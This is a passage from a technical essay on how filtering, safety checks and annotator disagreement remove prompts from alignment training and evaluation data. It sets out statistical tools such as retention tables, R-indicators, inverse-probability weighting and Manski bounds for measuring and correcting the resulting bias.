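The rules treat all these causes alike. Scores of −2, 2 and 2 could mean that one annotator likes short answers, that two missed a mistake, or that they disagree about hitting a dog. The best remedy depends on the cause. A vague request needs an answer that asks what the user meant, and a factual error needs checking. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference wrote a short reason for each choice, which a developer could use to sort the disputes by cause before deciding what to remove.

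Whether annotators disagree also depends on the pair of answers they compare. If one answer about assisted dying explains the law and the other ignores the question, nearly everyone will prefer the first. The prompt will be kept, but the comparison will teach the model little about values. If both answers are good but one is much longer, the prompt may be dropped because annotators disagree about length, not assisted dying. The developer could then recover it by having annotators compare two answers of similar length.

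### What reward models learn from disputed comparisons

Even if a developer keeps a disputed comparison, the reward model's scores may not reflect the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict the combined helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, then measured the average gap between its scores for the two answers in new comparisons.

| What the annotators thought | Average gap in predicted score |
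|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 1.57 |
| Mostly declared a tie | 0.86 |
| Diverged | 1.22 |
| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |

The reward model scored the answers further apart when people strongly disagreed than when they rated the answers as tied. Reinforcement learning with such a model would push toward one side of the dispute almost as hard as toward an answer that everyone preferred. Training on every annotator's rating separately made the score gaps smaller overall, but the gaps still did not distinguish disputed comparisons from agreed ones. Two large public reward models did no better on MultiPref.

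AI judges have a similar problem. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref named a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (73.8% of comparisons) as when they agreed (73.1%). When annotators disagreed about whether to refuse, it preferred the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who replaced human annotators with this judge would keep more disputed prompts, but the judge would settle most disputes over refusal in favor of complying.

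### Whether the disagreement is worth keeping

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should preserve disagreement as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German). They distinguish errors, such as an annotator misreading an instruction, from legitimate differences in judgment. Better training can reduce errors, but a dataset that removes legitimate differences misrepresents the people whose values it is meant to capture. Their argument is mainly ethical, so it would hold even if removing disagreement raised benchmark scores.

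Agreement among a few annotators can also be statistically unreliable. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two experts gave different verdicts half the time. Both pairs agreed among themselves on 2,885 of the 10,461 comparisons, but in 9.2% of those the experts and the crowd workers chose opposite winners. A developer who hired only one of the groups would have seen no dispute to remove in those cases. All four annotators agreed on only about 21% of the dataset, so requiring unanimity would discard almost 80% of it.

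These disputes do not seem to be mainly close calls. Jha sorted the comparisons by the quality gap between the two models that wrote the answers, and the experts' majority verdict differed from the crowd workers' about as often when the gap was large as when it was small.

The opposing argument is that many votes do not express a settled preference. The political scientist Philip Converse found in the 1960s that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues found similar behavior in alignment data. One annotator scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harm score of 100 in one wording and 0 in another. When two prompts had the same meaning, 16.7% of the annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points.

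Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts, but this result is harder to interpret. The less consistent half of the annotators rated content as less harmful than the other half did, so removing the most inconsistent people raised the average harm rating. A model trained on the remaining ratings would probably refuse more. The researchers treat consistency as a sign of a real preference, but the scale itself may explain part of the pattern, since someone who gives nearly everything a 95 will look consistent and also have a high average. They did not test whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

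Their study also gives some reason for more care with contested prompts than with ordinary ones. They classified 44 cases in which an annotator gave very different scores to an identical exchange. Annotators seemed to have no real opinion when the content was generic, but when it involved values, they mostly seemed to weigh different considerations each time. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues think these ratings carry some information and suggest interpreting them with caution, but they would exclude or downweight ratings from people with no real opinion.

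Removing doubtful labels often works well. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports higher scores on almost all benchmarks, for both a Llama and a Qwen model, after dropping comparisons that a separate reward model ranked in the opposite order. But many of those labels came from AI judges, and removing an AI judge's mistakes is very different from removing one side of a dispute among people. In UltraFeedback, one of the datasets involved, GPT-4 assigned the scores and matched human judgments only 59% to 68% of the time.

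Another option is to correct the label and keep the prompt. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reversed labels that conflicted with two reward models' predictions, and people agreed with 92% of the reversed labels they checked. This is a good way to save a prompt if the original label was wrong, but if the dispute is about values, it replaces a person's opinion with a model's prediction.

A developer can distinguish unstable opinions from real disputes by asking the same people twice. Suppose ten annotators split evenly on two prompts. A week later, all ten repeat their answers to the first prompt, but half of them change their answers to the second. The first prompt divides people with settled views, while the second may just be confusing. Rules that only count votes would treat both prompts the same way. Repeating a small sample of questions would be fairly cheap, but it would not reveal when annotators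 interpret a term differently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can be consistent and still disagree.

### Keeping disputed prompts in training

The simplest alternative to removal is to let the model learn from ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, adapted direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, which has no way to represent a tie, and Meta discarded pairs of similar answers when it used DPO for Llama 3. One of the replacements they tried, the Davidson model, gives ties a probability of their own:

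$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + 2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}$$

Here $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are $e$ raised to the power of each answer's reward, and $\nu$ controls how common ties are. With $\nu = 1$, two answers with equal rewards tie half the time. If their rewards differ by 4, the probability of a tie falls to 21%. Training on a tie therefore pulls the two rewards together.

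The researchers tested this on translation and summarization. Adding ties to ordinary DPO made the results worse, while the adapted versions could use them without that loss. However, the researchers automatically selected pairs of similar quality as ties, so the experiments do not cover disputes among people. A "tie" label could mean that nobody cares which answer wins or that half the annotators strongly prefer each one. The label is reasonable for two equally good summaries but misleading for the question about disciplining a pet.

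Keeping every annotator's vote preserves that distinction. Zhang and colleagues used individual votes to train reward models that predict a range of opinions about each answer. One version predicts a mean and a variance, so an answer that divides people can have the same mean as a mediocre one but a larger variance. It predicted which answer people would prefer as well as an ordinary reward model did, and was better at detecting disputes. Their best detector, which predicts how many annotators will choose each rating from 1 to 5, ranked a disputed comparison as more contentious than an agreed one about 65% of the time on HelpSteer2 (chance is 50%). That could help a developer decide which prompts need more annotators, but it is too unreliable to remove prompts automatically.

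A third approach is to train on controversial prompts separately. *Apertus* (2025), a paper on an open Swiss language model, does this. It uses Qwen3-32B to pick out prompts whose answers depend on a person's ideology, then adds prompts from two other collections, one of toxic prompts and one of conversations about values or controversial subjects. The result is 72,698 controversial prompts, 16% of the total, and 380,537 others.

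Qwen3-32B scored each answer to the controversial prompts from 1 to 9 according to the Swiss AI Charter, 11 principles that draw on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus-building. An ordinary reward model scored answers to the other prompts. The training method converts each score into a rank among ten answers that Apertus wrote to the same prompt. A controversial prompt can therefore be useful even if every answer scores poorly, and annotators don't have to agree first.

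The sorting matched human labels 73% of the time. Any two of the people who supplied those labels agreed on whether a prompt was controversial only 66% of the time. But a sorting mistake does less harm here than in a filter that deletes prompts, because a misclassified prompt still gets scored answers.

The larger concern is that a single model, Qwen3-32B, now settles the disputes. It selected the controversial prompts, wrote some of the candidate answers and scored them all, so it may have favored answers like its own. The developers surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter, and on average 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each principle. But people who agree that a chatbot should prevent harm can still disagree about what it should tell someone who asks about assisted dying. The developers tested whether Qwen3-32B could recognize answers that a model had deliberately made worse.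 They could also have asked the same 163 people to rate some of the answers it scored highest, to find out whether Swiss residents would accept how it handles disputes.

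## Recording the losses and testing whether they are random

A prompt about assisted dying can fall to a safety filter, a failed check or a split vote, and the finished dataset looks the same in each case. To tell these losses apart, the developer has to record them while the pipeline runs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the target population.
2. Give every prompt an identifier and log every removal.
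3. Tabulate retention rates by kind of prompt.
4. Fit a model that predicts which prompts survive.
5. Read a random sample of the drop set.

Nobody seems to have published all five for an alignment dataset, but survey statisticians and developers of pretraining data have worked out most of the parts.

### The loss record

Retention rates compare the training data with the pool, so they cannot show that a kind of prompt was missing from the pool itself. If a company leaves teenagers' chats out of its pool, for example, its retention table has no row for them. Before filtering, the developer should therefore compare the pool with a list of the kinds of prompt the model should handle, with a rough share for each. Traffic statistics can supply the shares for common kinds. Rare but serious kinds, such as messages from people who have just taken an overdose, need a minimum number of prompts instead,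 because their share of traffic may be close to zero.

Every prompt then gets an identifier, which its translations and rewrites also carry. The log needs an entry for each removal:

| What to record | What the developer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Stage and rule, with the rule's version | Which filter to change |
| Whether the prompt or the answer failed | Whether a new answer could save the prompt |
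| Number of tries and number of passes | How low the acceptance rate might be |
| Judge's score and the cutoff | How many prompts a looser cutoff would save |
| Annotators' votes and reasons | Whether they disagreed about style or values |

The number of tries matters because four failed tries are only weak evidence that a prompt is hard. A prompt with no passes in four tries could still have an acceptance rate as high as 53% (at 95% confidence), while for one with no passes in 100 tries the rate is probably below 3%.

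The recorded reasons also have to be specific. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For some of its general chat prompts, the researchers sampled eight answers and measured how closely each matched a reference answer. They removed prompts with a very low average score, which they considered either noisy or too difficult. A log that recorded only "low score" would not distinguish the two, although a noisy prompt should probably be removed and a difficult one may just need more tries. Another filter removed examples whose reasoning contained too many Chinese characters or reflected "Chinese political values". Because this filter checks the reasoning in the answer, a question about Taiwan could be dropped because of how one model reasoned about it, even though another model's answer might pass.

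A log can also be misleading about which filter matters most. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a pipeline for pretraining data, reports that language identification alone removed 81% of the tokens in a sample of web pages before the quality filters ran, so those filters had much less left to remove. Similarly, if a personal-data check and a safety filter would both reject the question from the man with HIV, the log attributes the removal to whichever ran first, but the other would still remove his prompt if the first were switched off. To find such overlaps, the developer can run every filter on a random sample of the pool without removing anything.

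Logging should start before the first exclusion, which is difficult when developers reuse filtered data. Before reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed prompts that the model answered correctly more than 62.5% of the time. To save compute and time, they used the filtered set as the starting point for the 32-billion-parameter version. A log that began with the larger model would miss the prompts removed in this step. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centric model, includes a detailed table of removals but gives no duplicate rate for a collection of 73.8 million documents because duplicates were removed upstream.

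A log of rejected prompts creates a privacy risk because it may be the most sensitive file the developer has. If a user opted out or asked for deletion, the developer should keep at most a count. For other prompts, the developer could restrict access to the text and delete it after the audit.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can do little of this for the leading commercial models. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents on six model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen) for answers to ten questions, including how the developers select prompts and whether they filter the preference data. Chalkidis found prompt selection "under-documented" and filtering "very under-specified", with no answer to the filtering question in the documents on Gemini, Gemma and Qwen.

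Most of the detail comes from 2022 and 2023. According to its InstructGPT paper, OpenAI removed near-duplicates, prompts longer than 1,000 tokens and prompts that contained personal information, and limited how many prompts each user contributed. Chalkidis found no further information on prompt selection for GPT-4 or later models. Anthropic reported in 2022 that it used a comparison only if the annotator's preference was stronger than the weakest option, which would exclude close calls. Meta's 2025 model card for Llama 4 mentions only classifiers that help select "high-quality prompts and responses".

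Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline, including trade secrecy, a shift of attention to reasoning and other new capabilities, and the growing use of AI feedback. The survey covers documents up to August 2025 and leaves out several developers that are more open, such as the Allen Institute for AI.

Suppose an outsider finds that a model gives poor answers about assisted dying. Without a loss record, they cannot tell whether few users asked about it, a filter removed the questions, or annotators disagreed about the answers. A list of filtering rules would narrow this down, but it would not show how many prompts each rule removed or what they were about. A developer could provide much of this information by publishing a retention table, without releasing any user prompts.

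### Retention tables

*Olmo 3* has enough information to build part of such a table. Before training the 32B model on demonstrations, Ettinger and colleagues took the 7B model's data and removed responses in which the model identified itself as another developer's, along with irrelevant prompts such as requests to generate a photo. They list the number of examples from each source for both models, so we can calculate each source's retention rate for this step.

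| Source | Before | After | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts (mathematics) | 752,997 | 752,997 | 100% |
| Aya (multilingual) | 98,597 | 97,156 | 98.5% |
| WildJailbreak (safety) | 41,100 | 40,002 | 97.3% |
| WildGuardMix (safety) | 38,315 | 36,673 | 95.7% |
| CoCoNot (safety) | 10,227 | 9,549 | 93.4% |
| WildChat (user chats) | 83,054 | 76,209 | 91.8% |
| All 16 sources | 2,268,468 | 2,253,916 | 99.4% |

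WildChat and the three safety sources made up less than 8% of the examples but 71% of the losses. Many of these removals were probably sensible, but those from CoCoNot are more concerning. CoCoNot contains requests that a model should not simply carry out, including some for things a text model can't do, such as making a picture. A filter for irrelevant prompts might remove the examples that teach a model to decline politely. The table counts examples, not unique prompts, and many of the mathematics prompts appear up to 16 times. It also covers only one late filter, so the losses over the whole pipeline were larger.

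Grouping dropped prompts by source is convenient, but a developer also needs drop rates by topic, language, length, difficulty, sensitivity and disagreement. The developer should count prompts as well as tokens, because a token count can hide the loss of many short questions. In *FLUX*, for example, a minimum-length rule removed 9 million documents that together held only 0.11% of the tokens.

Difficulty and disagreement are harder to track because a prompt has no measured acceptance rate until a model tries it, and no disagreement score until annotators vote. If a safety filter removed the most divisive prompts earlier, a table of retention by disagreement would omit them. Each retention rate should therefore appear with the number of prompts that entered that stage.

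Categories that are too broad can hide a total loss. *Jais 3* includes a collection of Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters and digits, often used in text messages. The default filters would have removed 100% of it, partly because they required a minimum share of Arabic script. After the developers switched off three rules, the filters removed 4.6%. A table with one row for "Arabic" could have hidden the original loss, because Arabizi would have been a small part of the total. A row for "English" would likewise hide the C4 blocklist's much heavier losses in African American English. Even splitting English into two varieties may not be enough, since the annotators who checked C4 for Deas and colleagues assigned a significant share of both the kept and the removed texts to other varieties.

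Testing features such as gender and region together can reveal more than testing each alone. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared how often pretraining filters removed mentions of Western men, Western women, and men and women from postcolonial countries. Filters for text quality affected men most. Those filters do not look for harmful text directly, so the paper concludes that this pattern is not a side effect of removing harmful text.

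A table can also be misleading if the same model filters the prompts and labels them. Suppose a guard model wrongly rejects 300 of 1,000 harmless questions about HIV. If the developer uses that model's labels in the table, the table will show that the pipeline kept every harmless prompt and removed every harmful one. Accurate labels would show that it kept only 70% of the harmless questions. Labels from a second guard model would help, but people should also label a random sample, because both models can make the same mistake. Similarly, the developer should measure difficulty on a fresh set of answers. If it reuses the eight answers that decide whether a prompt survives, every prompt that fails by bad luck will look hard.

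### Predicting which prompts survive

A table that breaks down losses by one feature at a time can show which prompts the pipeline loses, but not why. Suppose the pipeline filters only by length, keeping 95% of short prompts and 45% of long ones. If half the medical prompts are long but only a tenth of the others are, it will keep 70% of medical prompts and 90% of the rest. In a table by subject alone, this would look like a filter against medicine.

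To separate the two explanations, the developer can fit a model to all the recorded features together. A common choice is logistic regression, in which $\rho$ is the probability that a prompt survives and each $x$ is a feature:

$$\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots$$

In this example, the coefficient for length would be large and the one for medicine would be zero. The developer would then know to change the length limit. Medical prompts would still be under-represented, though, so a zero coefficient doesn't mean a subject is well covered.

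A plain logistic regression can miss losses that occur only when features combine, such as when a prompt is both long and in Polish. The developer can add terms for combinations or use a decision tree, and should test the model on prompts it was not fitted to. If the model predicts survival on those prompts no better than the overall retention rate does, there is no sign of selection on the recorded features, though there may be selection on unrecorded ones.

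### The R-indicator

Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response*, proposed a way to summarize such a model in one number. All three worked at Statistics Netherlands and wanted to compare surveys whose response rates said little about quality. Applied to prompts, their *R-indicator* is

$$R = 1 - 2S$$

where $S$ is the standard deviation of the retention probabilities. If every prompt has the same chance of survival, $S$ is 0 and $R$ is 1. The largest possible $S$ is 0.5, when half the prompts always survive and the other half never do, which makes $R$ equal to 0.

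In the pool of 10,000 prompts, the pipeline kept 95% of the 8,000 ordinary prompts, 50% of the 2,000 contested ones and 86% overall, so

$$S = \sqrt{0.8\,(0.95-0.86)^2 + 0.2\,(0.50-0.86)^2} = 0.18$$

and $R = 0.64$.

The value of $R$ depends on which features the developer recorded. If the pipeline lost all 300 prompts about assisted dying, $R$ would still be 0.64 if the model's only feature were whether each prompt was contested. Adding a tag for assisted dying would lower $R$ only to 0.59, even though the pipeline had lost the entire subject. Schouten and colleagues therefore want developers to report the list of features with every $R$ and to use the same list in every comparison.

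They also distinguish two meanings of "representative". In the weak sense, the average chance of response is the same in every recorded category. In the strong sense, it is the same for every person, which nobody can test in a survey because each person either responds or doesn't. A developer, however, can estimate each prompt's own chance of survival by running it through answer sampling many times.

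$R$ can also rise without the mix becoming more balanced. Halving both retention rates in the example would leave the mix unchanged, but $S$ would fall to 0.09 and $R$ would rise to 0.82. A filter that removes very little always gets a high $R$. Treating each of Olmo 3's 16 sources as a category gives an $R$ of 0.97 for the filter before the 32B model, but with so few prompts removed, $R$ could not have been lower than 0.84 whichever prompts they were.

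For this reason, Schouten and colleagues pair $R$ with a limit on how far the survivors' average for any feature $y$ could be from the pool's:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \frac{S \cdot S_y}{\bar{\rho}}$$

Here $S_y$ is the standard deviation of $y$ in the pool and $\bar{\rho}$ is the overall retention rate. For a yes-or-no feature, $S_y$ is at most 0.5, so the limit in the example is about 10 percentage points. Halving both retention rates doesn't change the limit, so it is a better measure than $R$ of how distorted the mix is. The limit holds only if the estimated probabilities are right, so selection on an unrecorded feature can cause a larger distortion.

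Small samples distort $R$ in both directions. If the developer keeps only statistically significant features, a small sample may leave none, which makes $R$ equal 1 by default. If it keeps every category, chance differences look like selection. For example, if a pipeline dropped 14% of prompts completely at random from 200 topics of 20 prompts each, the observed drop rates would vary enough to give an $R$ of about 0.84. *Estimation of an indicator of the representativeness of survey response* proposes corrections for bias in the estimate. A simple check is to shuffle the "kept" and "lost" labels among the prompts many times and see how low $R$ falls by chance.

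Even if $R$ is correct, a developer cannot tell from it whether the losses are harmful, because removing all the spam lowers $R$ as much as removing an equal number of medical questions.

### Why the loss rate does not show the bias

The error in an average calculated from the survivors is approximately

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\text{Cov}(\rho, y)}{\bar{\rho}}$$

The numerator is the covariance between a prompt's chance of survival and the feature of interest. If the two are uncorrelated, the bias is zero even when the pipeline discards 90% of its prompts. A high loss rate makes the denominator smaller, which magnifies any existing bias.

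Survey research supports this. In 2008, Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva compiled the results of 59 studies that had measured nonresponse bias. According to a report from the US National Academies, they found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias.

Reducing losses can make the remaining data less representative. In a 1998 Dutch survey that Schouten and colleagues describe, the response rate rose from 47.2% after one month to 59.7% after two. People with a parent born abroad made up 15.0% of the sample, but their share of respondents fell from 12.9% after the first month to 12.5% after the second because the extra interviews mostly reached people like those who had already answered.

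The follow-up method also matters. In 2005, Statistics Netherlands tried to reach people who had not answered its labor survey by sending specially trained interviewers with the full questionnaire and, in a separate approach, by using a one-to-three-minute questionnaire by phone, on paper or online.

| | Response rate | R |
|---|---|---|
| Original survey | 62.2% | 0.80 |
| With trained interviewers | 76.9% | 0.85 |
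| With the short questionnaire | 75.6% | 0.78 |

The two methods raised the response rate by similar amounts, but only the interviewers made the respondents more representative. The drop with the short questionnaire was not statistically significant.

The same could happen when a developer recovers lost prompts. If the developer recovered all 400 lost ordinary prompts in the example and none of the contested ones, retention would rise from 86% to 90%, but the share of contested prompts would fall from 11.6% to 11.1%.

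### What the surviving data cannot show

A retention model can show that losses depend on recorded features. It cannot show that they depend on nothing else, which is what missing at random (MAR) requires. Suppose 2,000 contested prompts have identical recorded features and the pipeline keeps 1,000 of them. Annotators think the model should answer 700 of those and refuse 300. Here are two explanations:

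| | Should answer | Should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 700 | 300 |
| Lost, if the label made no difference | 700 | 300 |
| Lost, if prompts to refuse were more likely to drop out | 300 | 700 |

If the label made no difference, the pipeline kept half of each group and the data are missing at random (MAR). Otherwise, it kept 70% of the prompts that the model should answer and 30% of those it should refuse, and the data are missing not at random (MNAR). Both explanations fit the developer's data exactly: 700 "answer" labels, 300 "refuse" labels and 1,000 missing labels.

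Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, proved that every MNAR model has a MAR counterpart that fits the observed data equally well. They build the counterpart by keeping everything the MNAR model implies about the observed data and replacing only its assumption about the missing values with one that satisfies MAR. The new model predicts different missing values. Statisticians do test MAR against MNAR, but Molenberghs and colleagues point out that such a test depends on assuming a particular form of MNAR model, and the data can't confirm that assumption.

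The developer can test whether the losses are random by having people label a random sample of the lost prompts, since their text usually survives. Collecting more data of the same kind would not help. If annotators say that the model should refuse 70% of the sample, compared with 30% of the kept prompts with the same recorded features, the loss is not missing at random (MAR) given those features. The developer should mix kept and lost prompts so that annotators don't know which is which. It also has to follow up on skipped items, because if annotators skip the same offensive comparisons again, the sample will have the same gap as the original data.

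Reading the sample can also uncover kinds of prompt that nobody thought to tag. In the example, assisted dying accounts for 300 of the 1,400 lost prompts, so a random sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one and would contain about four on average. A rarer subject that makes up 1% of the drop set would require a sample of about 300 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is worth doing even when the filter's rule is known. The researchers removed the 20% of examples in the Tülu 3 training data that would push a model most strongly in the same direction as unsafe answers. Such examples often look harmless, so tags for sensitive subjects might not have predicted which ones would be removed. When the researchers examined the removed examples, they found recurring patterns, including failed attempts to use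 software tools and arithmetic word problems.

The developer cannot sample conversations that users withheld. It could survey people who opted out and ask what subjects they discuss with chatbots, but those with the most sensitive conversations might also be the least willing to answer.

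## Correcting for the losses and bounding what remains unknown

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of prompts its trained model answers acceptably. It holds out 10,000 prompts from training and sends them through the same filters and checks as the training data. As in the earlier pool, 8,000 are ordinary and 2,000 are contested, and the pipeline keeps 95% of the ordinary prompts and half of the contested ones.

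The model can answer a lost prompt as easily as a surviving one, but the answer is harder to grade. Surviving prompts come with a reference answer or an agreed label, but a person usually has to read and judge the answer to a lost prompt. This extra work makes it tempting to grade only answers to surviving prompts.

### How far off the survivors are

Suppose the model succeeds on 90% of ordinary prompts and 60% of contested ones, whether or not they survive.

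| | Prompts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8,000 | 7,200 | 0.90 |
| Contested | 2,000 | 1,200 | 0.60 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 8,400 | 0.84 |
| Survivors only | 8,600 | 7,440 | 0.865 |

The survivors' success rate is 0.025 too high because the pipeline lost more of the prompts that the model finds difficult. The covariance formula for this bias gives the same figure and is short to derive. Let $y$ be 1 if the model succeeds on a prompt and 0 if it fails, with $\rho$ again the prompt's chance of survival. In a large pool, each prompt contributes to the survivors' average in proportion to $\rho$, so that average is close to $E[\rho y]/E[\rho]$. Subtracting the true average gives

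$$\frac{E[\rho y]}{E[\rho]} - E[y] = \frac{E[\rho y] - E[\rho]\,E[y]}{E[\rho]} = \frac{\text{Cov}(\rho, y)}{\bar{\rho}}$$

In the example, $E[\rho y]$ is $0.8 \times 0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.744$, and $E[\rho]\,E[y]$ is $0.86 \times 0.84 = 0.7224$. The covariance is therefore 0.0216, and dividing it by 0.86 gives 0.025.

The formula is only approximate for a particular dataset, because chance also affects which prompts survive. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that it becomes exact if $\rho$ is replaced by 1 for each prompt that survived and 0 for each that did not.

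### Weighting the survivors

Inverse-probability weighting corrects this error by counting each survivor $1/\rho$ times. An ordinary survivor counts as 1.05 prompts. A contested survivor counts as 2, one for itself and one for a contested prompt that the pipeline lost. The estimate is then

$$\frac{\frac{7{,}600}{0.95} \times 0.9 + \frac{1{,}000}{0.5} \times 0.6}{10{,}000} = 0.84$$

which is correct. This works because the losses are missing at random (MAR) once the developer knows whether a prompt is contested.

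The developer could also assign each lost prompt the average success rate of survivors of the same kind, which gives 0.84 too. *Multi-armed Bandits with Missing Outcome* (Mahrooghi, Moradi and colleagues, 2024) describes a "doubly robust" estimate that combines the two approaches. With enough data, it is correct if either the model of survival or the model of success is correct. In a simple case with two categories, all three methods give the same answer. The combined estimate is more useful when prompts differ in many features, such as length, language and difficulty, and the developer could easily misjudge how one of them affects survival.

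Weights become unstable when few prompts of a kind survive. If the pipeline kept only 5% of contested prompts, each of the 100 survivors would count 20 times. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. When 50% of contested prompts are kept, the 8,600 surviving prompts of all kinds are equivalent to about 8,050 equally weighted ones. At 5%, 7,700 prompts would survive, but they would be equivalent to only about 2,100.

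Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found a more extreme case in data from a German bank. The bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 loan applications and knew only whether those customers repaid. It had accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. The largest weight was 307, and the 4,000 weighted applications gave only as much information as 342 equally weighted ones. Leaving out new customers would make the weights much more even, but the bank most needed to learn about those customers. A developer could make the same mistake by dropping contested prompts from an evaluation because their weights are too large.

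### Kinds of prompt with no survivors

Weighting fails completely if no prompts of a kind survive. Suppose 300 of the contested prompts concern assisted dying, and the pipeline loses all of them. If the model succeeds on only 20% of them and on 60% of the other 1,700 contested prompts, the true overall success rate is 0.828.

If the developer has a tag for assisted dying, the weight for that subject is undefined (one divided by zero) because no prompts about it survived. Leaving the subject out gives 0.847, the success rate for a pool without it. If the developer only has the tag "contested", each contested survivor counts twice and the estimate is 0.84. This estimate uses questions about other disputes to represent questions about assisted dying, but nothing in the result shows that.

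If the developer grades none of the 300 answers, the success rate could be anywhere from 0.822 (if the model fails on all of them) to 0.852 (if it succeeds on all of them). This range assumes that weighting works for the other prompts.

### Why a larger sample does not help

Now suppose every subject has survivors, but the contested prompts are missing not at random (MNAR) because the lost ones are harder than the survivors. The model still succeeds on 60% of the surviving contested prompts but on only 30% of the lost ones. The true success rate falls to 0.81, while the weighted estimate is still 0.84 because neither the survivors nor their weights have changed.

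A bigger evaluation would have the same error. Meng breaks the error in the unweighted average into three factors:

$$\text{error} = r \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between survival and success, $f$ is the share of prompts that survive, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of success. In the example, the formula gives $0.35 \times 0.40 \times 0.39 = 0.055$, the gap between 0.865 and 0.81. The formula does not include the number of prompts. For a random sample of $n$ prompts, the typical error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks as $n$ grows.

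Setting the two errors equal shows that the 8,600 survivors are about as informative as 50 prompts drawn at random. If the pool had 10 million prompts and the same retention and success rates, the 8.6 million survivors would still be only about as informative as 50 random prompts. Weighting reduces the error to 0.03, which makes the survivors about as informative as 170 random prompts.

Even a tiny correlation can be harmful when $f$ is small. Meng estimated from a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and saying so in the survey was about −0.005. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, are only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The standard margin of error would be about 0.06 percentage points, but the actual error would be about 2.5 points.

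A developer cannot estimate $r$ from the surviving prompts alone, because that sample contains none of the lost ones. Meng suggests judging which values are plausible from past cases where the truth later became known, such as earlier elections. A developer could similarly use what it learned about the lost prompts when it evaluated its previous model, although this comparison would be less reliable if the filter has changed since then.

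The formula also assumes that the grades are right. Frauen and colleagues point out that if an AI judge favors long answers, grading more answers makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

### Bounds on the success rate

The economist Charles Manski studied what we can learn from incomplete data without assuming anything about the missing part. In the example, the model succeeded on 7,440 of the surviving prompts. If it failed on all 1,400 lost prompts, its success rate would be 0.744, and if it succeeded on all of them, 0.884. The true rate lies between these bounds, whatever the reason for the losses.

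The width of the range, 0.14, equals the share of prompts that were lost, so adding more prompts would not narrow it. For contested prompts alone, the bounds are 0.30 and 0.80, too far apart to be of much use. Assuming that the model does no better on lost prompts than on surviving prompts of the same kind lowers the upper bound for the whole pool to 0.84. That assumption seems reasonable for prompts that failed a difficult check, but less so for prompts that a crude word filter removed.

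A pattern-mixture model gives the survivors and the lost prompts separate success rates, and the developer specifies the gap between them. The baseline in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) assumes no gap once the recorded features are the same. To see how much this assumption matters, the developer can vary it. Suppose the success rate on lost contested prompts is $0.6 - \delta$. These prompts make up 10% of the pool, so the overall success rate is

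$$0.84 - 0.1\,\delta$$

If the developer requires a success rate of at least 0.80 before release, the model passes unless $\delta$ is more than 0.4, which would mean that it succeeds on fewer than 20% of the lost contested prompts. The pipeline's data cannot rule this out, but people who know the prompts may be able to judge whether it is likely.

A developer can also assume a limit on how strongly survival depends on success. Suppose contested prompts that the model handles well are between 1/1.65 and 1.65 times as likely to survive as those it handles badly. If the ordinary prompts are missing at random, the overall success rate is then between 0.815 and 0.862. This range excludes the true value of 0.81 because the actual ratio in the example is 1.83. A narrower range is helpful only if the developer has a good reason for the assumed limit.

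Bücker applied a limit of 1.65 to the bank's existing customers. Among accepted customers, nine features, such as age and occupation, had a statistically significant association with repayment. Three of these were no longer significant when Bücker estimated the associations for all existing customers who had applied, even assuming that acceptance did not depend on repayment beyond the recorded features. With the limit applied, only the association for customers in the worst credit-rating class still had a clear direction after allowing for sampling error.

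### Grading a random sample of the lost prompts

A random sample of the lost prompts, which can test whether the losses are random, can also correct the estimate if people grade the model's answers. Suppose they grade 200 of the 1,400. They would find about 94 acceptable answers (47%), and the combined estimate would be

$$0.86 \times 0.865 + 0.14 \times 0.47 = 0.81$$

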